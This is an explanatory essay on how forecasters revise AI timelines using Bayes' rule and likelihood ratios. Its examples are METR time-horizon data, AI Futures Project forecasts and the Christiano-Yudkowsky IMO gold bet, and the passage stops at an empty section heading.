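# How Researchers Should Update AI Timelines on Results They Already Expected

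## What AI timelines are and what it means to expect a result

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a particular level of ability, such as doing all the programming at a company that builds AI. People who work on AI safety and policy use timelines to judge how soon their work has to be ready. Since nobody knows the date, a careful forecaster gives a probability distribution, with a percentage chance that AI will reach that level by the end of 2027, another for 2030, and usually some chance of "after 2070" or "never". The forecaster revises this distribution as results arrive, and many of those results come out as predicted. People with quite different timelines may have predicted the same result, so it can be a mistake either to ignore an expected result or to count it as a success for one's own forecast.

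Most people quote a timeline by its median, the date by which they think the milestone is as likely as not to have arrived. That leaves out most of the forecast. The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario and set of forecasts that it published in April 2025. Three of its members, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave these dates in August for a milestone they call the Automated Coder:

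| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by (median) | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Halstead's and Lifland's medians are only a year apart, but Lifland leaves a 10% chance of arrival after October 2070, two decades later than Halstead's 90% date. Kokotajlo's and Halstead's medians are 14 months apart, and their 10% dates are the same. Because the forecasts have long right-hand tails, a result that counted only against the slowest scenarios might bring Lifland's 90% date forward by decades and the median by a few months.

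All three forecasts assume that development goes as fast as technically feasible. A forecaster who allows for a war, a chip shortage or a government-imposed pause could hold the same opinion about the technology and still give later dates.

### The milestones

The Automated Coder is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is a more advanced AI, with which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The same group also forecasts "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", which beats top human experts at virtually every task. Transformative AI, an older and looser term, usually means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. It describes an effect on society, which could come years after the abilities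 that cause it.

Two people may seem to disagree about timelines when they only mean different milestones. Kokotajlo's August median for the Automated Coder was November 2027. He also gave SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, according to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). If two speakers on a panel gave these dates without naming the milestones, the audience would think they disagreed.

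A timeline can also move because the forecaster changes their mind about what the milestone requires. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid 2028. The change came partly from faster measured progress and partly from Kokotajlo's new estimate that an AI would need to handle tasks that take a human one year, rather than three.

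### Credence, prior and posterior

A credence is a degree of belief, given as a probability. Suppose you have a credence of 40% that your neighbours are away on holiday, and at nine in the evening you see that their windows are dark. Your prior is the 40% credence you held before this observation, and your posterior is the credence you should hold after it.

To get from one to the other you need two conditional probabilities, meaning probabilities of one thing on the assumption that another is true. Say that dark windows at nine are 95% likely if the neighbours are on holiday, and 20% likely if they are not, since they sometimes go out to dinner. Now imagine a hundred such evenings. On 40 of them the neighbours are on holiday, and the windows are dark on 38 of those. On the other 60 the windows are dark 12 times. That makes 50 dark evenings, 38 of them holidays, so the posterior is 76%:

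P(holiday | dark) = (0.40 × 0.95) / (0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.20) = 0.38 / 0.50 = 0.76

This is Bayes' rule. The 0.50 on the bottom is the overall probability of dark windows, averaged over both possibilities.

You learn almost nothing from the same observation at two in the morning. Dark windows are then 99% likely if the neighbours are on holiday and perhaps 95% likely if they are at home asleep, so the posterior is 41%, barely above where you started. The holiday hypothesis predicted dark windows even more firmly than it did at nine, but the other hypothesis now predicted them almost as firmly. The size of the update depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more likely the observation is under one hypothesis than under the other.

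In AI forecasting, the hypotheses are views about how AI will progress. For example, coding ability might keep doubling at its recent rate, it might flatten out, or AI might speed up its own development. Most forecasters give weight to more than one hypothesis. Lifland and colleagues do this explicitly, using three methods to estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive. The methods extrapolate from the length of task AI can do, how much AI speeds up programmers, and AI companies' revenue. Each author gives each method a weight, and the weighted mixture is that author's timeline.

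### The results that arrive

The most common kind of result is a benchmark score, which measures how well a model does on a fixed set of test problems. A single benchmark quickly becomes less useful as models approach the maximum score, so analysts look for trends across several measures. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, fitted several candidate curves to past data on four measures of capability, checked how well each curve predicted data left out of the fitting, and found strong evidence of acceleration on three of the four.

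Dated predictions are a second source, because they can be checked once their dates arrive. Some are formal forecasting questions with a deadline and a rule for deciding the answer, and others appear in longer works. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) reviewed their own scenario in February and found that the quantities it had predicted were advancing at about 65% of the pace it had described. In July, with more data, they raised that figure to about 75%. Such grades depend partly on how the predictions are averaged. The headline figure averages over categories of prediction, and averaging over individual predictions instead already gave 75% in February.

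Other measurements come from inside the companies. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how the team examined internal performance data, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at roughly twice their earlier pace on well-defined tasks, with estimates ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. Forecasters dispute how far that should move a timeline. Outsiders cannot fully check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

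Internal data can also suggest that AI is less capable than benchmark scores imply. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared the length of task that AI completes at 80% reliability in real work at OpenAI and Google with task lengths estimated from benchmark scores. The estimates were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's.

### How METR measures a time horizon

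Those task lengths come from METR's time horizon, the measure that timeline forecasters argue about most. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time.

METR starts from a collection of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each self-contained and with a success criterion that a computer can check. It pays skilled professionals to attempt them, and for most tasks it takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. Where it has no reliable human times, it uses an estimate. The AI model then tries every task several times (typically eight, according to METR (2026) in a note on its modelling assumptions), and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. Finally METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the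 results, which can be written

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the task's length and β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h the formula gives one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. METR reads an 80% horizon off the same curve, and it is always shorter. With β equal to 1 it would be a quarter of h.

The term "time horizon" is misleading. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they can do, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the AI works unattended for two hours. An AI with a two-hour horizon also can't necessarily do every two-hour job. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes on METR's first set of tasks, but on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third,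 and had mixed results on the rest. METR also measures task length by how long the task takes people who are new to it, and they are slower than a professional in a familiar job.

The doubling time is how long it takes the horizon of the best models to double. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of 228 tasks in January, it estimated a doubling time of 196 days over the whole period since 2019, 131 days since 2023, and 89 days since 2024. These correspond to growth of roughly 3.6-fold, 7-fold and 17-fold a year. The best model in METR's January figures, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. Reaching a working month of 160 hours would take five more doublings, or two years and eight months at the slowest of the three rates and under 15 months at the fastest. Much of the disagreement between timelines is about which of these trends will hold, and for how long.

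Time horizon estimates for individual models are uncertain. METR's estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes when METR changed its tasks. The new set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed humans on only five of them. By May 2026 METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The trend looks more reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included, and no variation moved the doubling time by more than 10%, though a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But the rerun kept METR's tasks. Changing the tasks cut the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, so the choice of tasks probably affects the trend more than the timing of the humans does.

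METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), was published on November 20, and the full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially, but that models are weaker at work that needs judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

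### Three meanings of "I expected that"

In June 2026, METR (2026) summarised its tests of Claude Mythos 5, then an unreleased Anthropic model. The model had solved some tasks that no public model had solved, and METR judged the results consistent with "a roughly on-trend capability advancement". Many people could have said "I expected that" and meant different things by it.

One person who says they expected a result means that their favoured view gave it a high probability, like the holiday-maker's 95%. They should grow more confident in that view only if the rival views they take seriously gave the result a lower probability. For example, in August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) revisited arguments for very fast progress that year, which had seemed reasonably compelling and might have meant an eight-hour horizon by then. Progress turned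 out only somewhat faster than the historical rate. Somebody who had favoured steady growth saw roughly what they had predicted, but still had good reason to gain confidence because a serious rival view had predicted much faster progress.

Another person who says they expected a result means that they gave it a high probability overall, averaged over all the views they take seriously. Such a result can't raise their credence in any view by much, but it can remove most of their credence in a view they already thought unlikely, if that view gave the result a low probability.

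These two meanings can differ even in published forecasts. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that METR's Anthropic report implied that AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold. The most aggressive version of their forecasting model had given less than a 4% probability to a speed-up that large by that month. That figure shows how badly the model did, but the forecasters themselves might have given a different probability, since people can allow for their own model being wrong.

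In the last sense, expecting a result only means not feeling surprised on hearing the news. People can be unsurprised by a result they would have given a 20% chance the day before. To decide how much to update, they first have to work out what probability they would have given it beforehand, and they have to do this already knowing the result.

Writing the forecast down avoids the problem. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would be below about 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be above about 40 (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra did not take the 12-hour estimate literally, but with ten months of the year left, judged the January forecast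 "much too conservative".

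## The likelihood ratio, tested on the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad result

Cotra assigned a probability to a result in advance, but to judge how strong the result is as evidence, you also need its probability under competing views. The calculation is easiest with Bayes' rule in odds form.

### Bayes' theorem in odds form

The odds on one hypothesis against another are the ratio of their probabilities. If you have a 40% credence that the neighbours are on holiday, and so 60% that they are not, the odds are 40 to 60, or 2 to 3. Take any two rival hypotheses A and B, and some evidence E. Bayes' rule for each of them is

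P(A | E) = P(E | A) × P(A) / P(E)

P(B | E) = P(E | B) × P(B) / P(E)

Both lines have the same P(E) on the bottom, so it cancels when you divide the first by the second:

P(A | E) / P(B | E) = [P(E | A) / P(E | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

The posterior odds are the likelihood ratio times the prior odds. Dark windows at nine in the evening had a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.20, or 4.75. Multiplying the prior odds of 2 to 3 by 4.75 gives 9.5 to 3, which is a probability of 76%, the same as before.

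The odds form is more practical in arguments about AI because the likelihood ratio involves only the two views you are comparing, while calculating P(E) would require a complete list of views with a credence for each. Two people with very different priors can agree on the ratio, and each then multiplies their own odds by it.

People combine several results by multiplying their likelihood ratios. They often find adding easier, so they take the base-2 logarithm of each ratio, which is measured in bits. One bit doubles the odds, two bits quadruple them, and a result that both hypotheses predicted equally firmly is worth zero bits. The dark windows were worth about 2.2 bits at nine in the evening and 0.06 bits at two in the morning. One bit has the most effect on a credence near the middle. It raises a credence of 50% to 67%, but a credence of 1% only to 2%. Someone who starts at 1% needs between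 six and seven bits to reach even odds.

### Three views and one result

Suppose a forecaster has credences of 0.3 in short timelines, 0.4 in medium timelines and 0.3 in long ones, and a new model then does well on some test. This result had a probability of 0.95 under short timelines and 0.9 under medium ones. How much the forecaster learns depends almost entirely on its probability under long timelines. The table shows the posteriors if that probability was 0.8 and if it was 0.2.

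| View | Prior | Posterior if the long view gave 0.8 | Posterior if the long view gave 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Medium | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| Long | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.09 |

Each probability in the third column is the prior times its likelihood (0.285, 0.36 and 0.24), divided by the sum of these products, 0.885. Although the result was almost certain under the short view, the probability of that view rises only from 0.30 to 0.32. In the last column, the products sum to 0.705 and the probability of the short view rises to 0.40.

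Even in the last column, the medium view gains slightly more than the short one. The likelihood ratio between those two is 0.95 / 0.9, or about 1.06, so the probability the long view loses goes to them roughly in proportion to their priors. Someone with short timelines has some reason to be pleased by this result, but so does someone with medium timelines.

In conversation people often compare one view with everything else, such as short timelines against "not short". "Not short" is a bundle of views that disagree with each other, so its likelihood has to be an average over them, weighted by how much credence each one has:

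P(result | not short) = (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2) / (0.4 + 0.3) = 0.60

The likelihood ratio for short against not short is then 0.95 / 0.60 = 1.58, or 0.66 bits. If the result's probability under the long view were 0.8, the average for not short would be 0.86 and the ratio would be 1.11, or 0.15 bits.

Because the weights are credences, two people can agree on every likelihood and still get different ratios. Suppose a second forecaster also has 0.3 on short timelines, but 0.1 on medium and 0.6 on long. The likelihood of the result under "not short" is then only 0.30, and this forecaster's credence in short timelines rises from 0.30 to 0.58. The weights also change as results come in. Suppose the first forecaster, now at 0.40 on short timelines, sees another result with the same likelihoods under short, medium and long timelines. Little credence remains on long timelines, so "not short" is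 now mostly medium, and its likelihood is 0.80. The forecaster's credence in short timelines rises from 0.40 to 0.45, about half the gain from the first result.

### Vague views and loose wording

The probabilities a view assigns to all possible outcomes must add up to 1. On a benchmark scored from 0 to 100, a precise view might assign 60% to a score between 70 and 80 and spread the other 40% evenly over the nine remaining ten-point bands, while a vague view assigns 10% to each band. If the model scores 74, the result is 2.6 bits of evidence for the precise view, which gave it six times the probability, even though the vague view also allowed for it. If the score had been 45, the evidence would have favored the vague view by 1.2 bits.

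If we describe the same score of 74 only as "above 50", the likelihood ratio falls from 6 to about 1.6, because the precise view gave that outcome a 78% probability and the vague view gave it 50%. If we describe it as "AI did well", the ratio depends on what "well" means. The looser wording discards most of the evidence, so researchers should use the most detailed description they have. Someone who knows the score was 74 but argues from "above 50" leaves out something they know, and can easily fall into doing so only when it helps their side.

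### The bet between Christiano and Yudkowsky

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a good test of these ideas because two people who disagreed about AI gave probabilities for a result more than three years before it happened. One of them also wrote down how he would update.

The IMO is a yearly contest for pre-university students. Contestants get three problems on each of two days, with four and a half hours per day to solve them. Each problem is worth seven points, and graders give full marks only for a rigorous proof. About 8% of contestants win gold, which requires five complete solutions in most years and four in some.

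In November 2021 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, were debating how abruptly AI would advance. They had trouble finding a question that separated their views and would be answered soon, but they found one in whether an AI built before the contest could win gold at the IMO in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano put the probability at about 8% and Yudkowsky at no less than 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those years. He defined the hardest problem as problem 6, except that it would be problem 3 if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra.

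Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, then said how much credit each outcome should earn. A gold medal would earn Yudkowsky one bit, since his 16% was twice Christiano's 8%. If no AI won gold, the ratio would be 0.92 / 0.84, or 1.10 in Christiano's favour, which is about an eighth of a bit. Yudkowsky stood to gain about eight times as much credit as he could lose, which is reasonable because both men thought gold was unlikely.

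Christiano suspected that Yudkowsky would want more than one bit for a gold and invited him to name a higher figure in advance. At 32%, Yudkowsky would have gained two bits from a gold and lost 0.44 bits without one. He didn't name a higher figure, so Christiano treated his forecast as a flat 16%. Yudkowsky made no forecast about the hardest problem, so there was no likelihood ratio, and Christiano's 4% forecast could not gain or lose him any bits against Yudkowsky.

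Christiano also said that a gold by 2025 would raise his credence in transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%. That would double his odds from 1:3 to 2:3, which implies that he considered a gold twice as likely if transformative AI was coming by 2040 as if it was not. His credence in a "hard takeoff", a very abrupt rise in AI's abilities, would go from 30% to 50%, which implies a likelihood ratio of 2.3.

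The ratio for transformative AI compares two states of the world, so it is a coincidence that it equals the ratio between the two forecasters. An overall probability of 8% for gold, a ratio of 2 and a prior of 25% imply that Christiano gave gold a 12.8% chance if transformative AI was coming by 2040 and a 6.4% chance if it wasn't. Gold was unlikely either way, but it would still have been fairly strong evidence. No gold would have moved him only from 25% to just under 24%.

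### Whether the bet could carry a full bit

Christiano's post originally added that anyone who had trusted him and Yudkowsky equally should give Yudkowsky twice the weight after a gold. A commenter objected that this was far too strong, particularly as neither man had put much effort into the question. They would have moved the weights to about 1.05 to 1, an update of 0.07 bits.

Christiano replied that the 2 to 1 figure came from treating the two of them as experts in a weighted mixture, where each expert's weight is multiplied by the probability they gave to what happened. He agreed, though, that it was unreasonable as advice, and moved it to a footnote. The bet, he wrote, only compared what each man had come up with after a few hours' thought. But people wanted to know whose model of AI was right.

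This is another case of the problem of composite views. Christiano's general view of AI is compatible with many forecasts for the IMO, and someone who shared that view might have said 5% or 15% after studying old exam papers. The likelihood of gold on his general view is an average over all those forecasts, and the likelihood on Yudkowsky's general view is likewise an average over the forecasts compatible with it. The two averages could easily be much closer together than 8% and 16%.

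Both numbers were rather accidental. Yudkowsky got to 16% by doubling the 8% then on Metaculus, a public forecasting site. Christiano started below 4% and raised his estimate to 8% the same week after looking at past problems and medal thresholds, as he later explained in a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. He had seen no new AI results in that time. If they had fixed the bet a few days earlier, the same gold medal would have provided two bits of evidence.

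One bit is therefore a fair score for the two forecasts but too high for the two theories. Christiano himself had listed several things the bet didn't test. For instance, few people had invested in theorem proving, so a sudden jump there would be little evidence about whether progress is smooth in fields where many companies compete. The commenter's 0.07 bits may be closer for the theories, though nobody has a good way to calculate the right number.

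### From silver to gold

The bet was about a single event, but the evidence on it came in over several years. In July 2024, Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) announced that two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, had reached silver level by solving four of that year's six problems, for 28 points out of 42. AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

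One of its solutions was to problem 6, which almost no human contestant solved. But problem 6 was algebra that year and problem 3 was combinatorics, so by Christiano's rule problem 3 was the hardest, and AlphaProof had failed on it. With the simpler wording "solves problem 6", the event to which he gave 4% would have seemed to come true in 2024, apart from the time limit. (AlphaProof had several days.)

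Christiano said in 2022 that he would make none of his updates for a bronze or silver medal. That makes sense if silver is the best that AI manages by the deadline, but a silver with another contest still to come makes gold more likely. The play-money prediction market on the bet, on the site Manifold, stood near 69% when the news broke.

If a reader who started at 12%, midway between the two forecasts, was right to move to 69% on the silver, then Yudkowsky had earned nearly two thirds of his bit a year before any AI won gold. For that move to be right, the news had to be about 16 times as likely if a gold was on its way as if it was not. Yudkowsky gave gold 16%, so the relative likelihood of the news on his forecast was 0.16 × 16 + 0.84 × 1, or 3.40. On Christiano's forecast of 8%, it was 0.08 × 16 + 0.92 × 1, or 2.20. The ratio is 1.55, which is 0.63 bits.

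Participants in the forum thread *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* recalled that the market had stood around 85% and then dropped to about 40% before OpenAI's announcement. One likely reason is that no company had said it would compete. On 19 July 2025 OpenAI announced a gold-level score, and Google DeepMind (2025) followed on 21 July. Both had solved the first five problems but not the sixth, scoring 35 points, which was exactly the gold threshold. Christiano confirmed that the market should resolve to yes.

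The table repeats the calculation for each stage. It assumes that the two men disagreed only about how likely gold was, and would have interpreted all the news in between the same way.

| Stage | Chance of gold | Yudkowsky's credit so far |
|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | 12% (midpoint of the two forecasts) | 0 bits |
| July 2024, after the silver | 69% | 0.63 bits |
| Early 2025 | about 85% | 0.82 bits |
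| July 2025, just before the announcements | about 40% | 0.31 bits |
| After the gold | 100% | 1 bit |

The total update is one bit regardless of the path, but how much of it remained in July 2025 depended on the reader's probability just before the result. A reader who had followed the market down to 40% had 0.69 bits left to add, while one who had stayed at 85% had 0.18. Anyone who had already updated on the silver and then added the whole bit in July would have counted the silver twice.

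### What Epoch AI expected to learn, and what it learned

Before the contest, Epoch AI published an article by Greg Burnham on what the possible results would mean. Burnham called medals "a fickle metric" because the gold threshold depends on how well human contestants do, and people and AI systems find different problems hard. An AI could win gold in a year when the problems happened to suit it.

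Burnham gave AlphaProof a 70% chance of gold if Google released its results. Nearly all of that 70% assumed that AlphaProof would solve the problems by brute force, as it did in its long, tedious case-by-case proof of problem 6 in 2024. Such a gold would barely have changed Burnham's mind. The interesting outcome was a creative solution, especially to a hard combinatorics problem, and Burnham gave AlphaProof a 5% chance of one. General-purpose language models had been weak at writing proofs, and Burnham gave a 60% chance that at least one would solve three problems. He gave a 5% chance that a language model would produce a creative solution or solve problem 3 or problem 6.

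Two language models then solved problem 3, so on a literal reading the 5% outcome had happened. But the follow-up, Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), argued that the gold medals showed little about progress in AI's abilities.

The argument rests on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, whose scale runs up to 50 for a "brutal" problem. The models solved the five problems rated 5, 15, 15, 20 and 25, but not the sixth, which was rated 50. Only one other IMO since 2000 had five problems rated 25 or below. Google's Gemini Deep Think had already solved a problem rated 30 from the US national olympiad, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 in 2024. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was publicly available before the contest, solved the problem rated 25 when given several attempts. So the exam had five problems that the best systems could probably already solve, one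 far harder than any they had solved, and none of intermediate difficulty.

You might suspect an excuse here, since Burnham had put 5% on something that then happened. But the likelihood of the result has two parts:

P(result | view) = P(these problems | view) × P(this score | these problems, view)

The organisers' choice of problems has nothing to do with which view of AI is right, so the probability of that choice is the same under every view and cancels out of the likelihood ratio. The result was improbable in advance largely because problem 3 is usually hard, and that year it wasn't. Given the ratings, the view that AI in July 2025 could solve problems rated up to 30 and the view that it could solve problems rated up to 45 both predict that it would solve the first five problems and not the sixth. The result is evidence only against views on which AI could already solve problems rated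 50 or still failed on easy ones. A problem rated 35 or 40 would have distinguished between the remaining views.

Epoch AI's verdict is convincing about how hard a problem AI could solve, but less convincing about how the models solved the problems. Epoch AI counted reliability as an accomplishment, because the models had one submission per problem and produced five proofs without a logical gap. On the day of OpenAI's announcement, Burnham also wrote that language models had improved at proofs sooner than expected. Noam Brown of OpenAI said in a post reproduced by Willison (2025) that the result had surprised many of the company's researchers.

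The wording of the result matters here too. In *thebayesian's Shortform*, the forum user thebayesian found it unsurprising that Google DeepMind had won gold, since the problems were easy and the previous year's specialised systems might have managed it. The same user was "pretty surprised" that a general reasoning model had done it in the way OpenAI described. Google's system turned out to be a general language model too, working in ordinary language within the time limit. The statement "Google DeepMind won gold" was true but omitted these details, which would have been evidence.

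### One event, measured against 2022 and against July 2025

In 2022 most forecasters thought a gold by 2025 very unlikely. That year 169 domain experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records at predicting events) took part in a forecasting tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the superforecasters gave the July 2025 gold a 2.3% probability and the domain experts 8.6%. Christiano's 8% therefore scored 1.8 bits better than the superforecasters' forecast, though one bit worse than Yudkowsky's. Alexander Wei, who led OpenAI's IMO work, predicted in 2021 that by July 2025 AI would score 30% on MATH, a much easier set of competition problems, and thought everyone else was too optimistic.

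For someone with beliefs like these, the gold warrants a large update. But forecasters had made most of that update by the summer of 2025. The median forecast for the first AI gold was 2043 in July 2021, 2029 a year later, 2028 in 2023 and 2026 in 2024, according to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (Mowshowitz, 2025). The first year's revision closed fourteen of the eighteen years between the 2021 forecast and the actual date. Christiano's beliefs had moved too. Before the 2025 contest he wrote that public progress in maths had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected.

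For two results that arrive one after the other, the odds form becomes

total ratio = [P(first | A) / P(first | B)] × [P(second | A, first) / P(second | B, first)]

The second factor uses the probability of the second result given the first. In 2022, some views gave gold a low probability for several reasons, including the possibility that AI would make little headway with proofs of any kind. By July 2025, AlphaProof's silver and Deep Think's result on the US olympiad had ruled that out, and the remaining views gave fairly similar probabilities to AI solving five easy or medium problems. The second factor was therefore close to 1 for most questions about AI's abilities, even though the product of all the factors since 2022 was large.

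This also limits what you can do with Christiano's planned move from 25% to 40%. By July 2025, as Mowshowitz points out, many people had gone far past 40% for transformative AI by 2040. Suppose someone had risen from 25% to 60% since 2022, partly because AI had become better at mathematics. Applying the same doubling of odds on the day of the gold would take them to 75%, but it would count some of the evidence twice. Christiano had also said in 2022 that a gold without a solution to the hardest problem would move him less than the full amount, and problem 6, the hardest in 2025 by his rule, went unsolved.

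Commenters on *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* disagreed partly because they were asking different questions. Cole Wyeth wrote that the headline result "was obviously going to happen" and was no update for anyone paying attention. Garrett Baker replied that a result that is bound to happen eventually is different from one that happens now, at this particular company. Wyeth had bet on yes when the price was around 20%, and mainly cared about whether language models would run into a limit on original work. Gold was weak evidence on that question because Wyeth expected the models to manage routine proofs whether or not the limit existed. Wyeth later conceded that it was perhaps a small update. But a timeline is a forecast of dates, so the result to update on is "gold by July 2025", which traders had put at only about 40% just before the announcement.

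## When rival views predict the same result

By July 2025 the main rival views gave similar odds on an Olympiad gold, so the medal did little to decide between them. This problem recurs in timeline disputes. In May 2022 DeepMind released Gato, a single neural network that could caption images, play Atari games and stack blocks with a robot arm, and members of an online forum discussed how far it should shorten timelines. One commenter wrote that the previous two years had gone roughly as some people at leading AI companies expected. Those people thought artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that can do nearly any intellectual task a person can) would arrive in the second half of the 2020s. The commenter then added a correction, saying that people with 30-year timelines, notably Ajeya Cotra and Paul Christiano, had also correctly predicted those two years.

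The correction removes most of the evidence for short timelines over 30-year ones. Both views had predicted the results of those two years, so the results could not strongly favor either over the other, though they did favor both over any view that AI would stall.

Another commenter doubted that the news counted against Cotra's 2020 forecast, which used several biological comparisons to estimate the computing power needed for transformative AI. This commenter had mainly become more confident in the comparison with the computation a human brain does in a lifetime, which gives the lowest estimate and so the earliest dates. A result that several views predicted can therefore still change a timeline by moving credence between versions of the same view.

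Correct predictions for 2020 to 2022 did not make the 30-year forecast reliable. By November 2026, Christiano gave a one in three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year if there was no slowdown, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*.

Rival views make similar near-term predictions partly because they all have to fit the same past. People abandon or revise a view that can't explain current AI, and for the next year or two the remaining views mostly extend the same trends. They differ on later events, such as whether AI will greatly speed up its own development, and those events have little effect on next year's test scores.

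### Different curves through the same points

METR's time horizon data are a good example because you can write each view as an equation. Growth is exponential if the horizon takes a fixed time to double, and faster than exponential if each doubling takes less time than the one before. On an S-curve, growth eventually slows and the horizon levels off at a ceiling. The usual S-curve is the logistic

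h(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

where L is the ceiling, k sets the speed of growth and t₀ is the inflection point, the date at which the horizon reaches half of L. Long before t₀ this is almost the same as the exponential L·e^(k(t − t₀)). It falls below that exponential by exactly the fraction of the ceiling it has reached, so a horizon at 10% of its ceiling is only 10% below the exponential. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and nobody could detect a 10% shortfall in data like that. METR prefers the exponential because it has seen no slowdown, and warns that small differences in early data can produce wildly different ceilings.

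*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four curves to the data set that METR introduced in January 2026. It used a statistical model from educational testing, which estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the students together. The four curves fitted about equally well, but gave very different forecasts:

| Curve | One-month horizon (95% interval) | 125-year horizon (95% interval) |
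|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Quadratic (faster than exponential) | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| Power law (faster than exponential here) | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
| S-curve | almost never | almost never |

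The author's advice on choosing between them was "Your priors rule here." That was fair given the data at the time, but the table also provides a way to test them. The exponential gives at most a 2.5% chance of a one-month horizon by the end of 2027, while the quadratic gives about 50%. If AI reaches that horizon by then, the result favors the quadratic by at least four bits. If it doesn't, the result favors the exponential by about one bit. The result will be hard to measure, because measurements using METR's January tasks become unreliable above 16 hours.

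*Hyperbolic trend with upcoming singularity fits METR* argues for a curve that reaches infinity on a definite date. A commenter fitted an exponential by the same method and got a smaller total error, 0.107 against 0.141 for the hyperbolic curve. The four-curve analysis also tried a curve that reaches infinity, and the data barely changed the prior estimate of the singularity's date.

Whether progress looks steady or accelerating also depends on the scale. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) estimates that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both steps multiply the length by about ten. If so, ability could be accelerating even while the time horizon doubles at a constant rate.

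Researchers can test faster-than-exponential views early if someone draws a specific forecast curve. In August 2025, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gave METR's figures for GPT-5, including an 80% time horizon of 25 minutes. A user called β-redex then compared that horizon with a curve from *AI 2027* that reached four hours by the end of the year, and called the gap strong evidence against that model. Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, had an 80% horizon of about 42 minutes on METR's figures. This result was strong evidence against the *AI 2027* curve, but weaker evidence against faster-than-exponential growth in general, which might have started later or more gently.

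### A sceptic who named the evidence in advance

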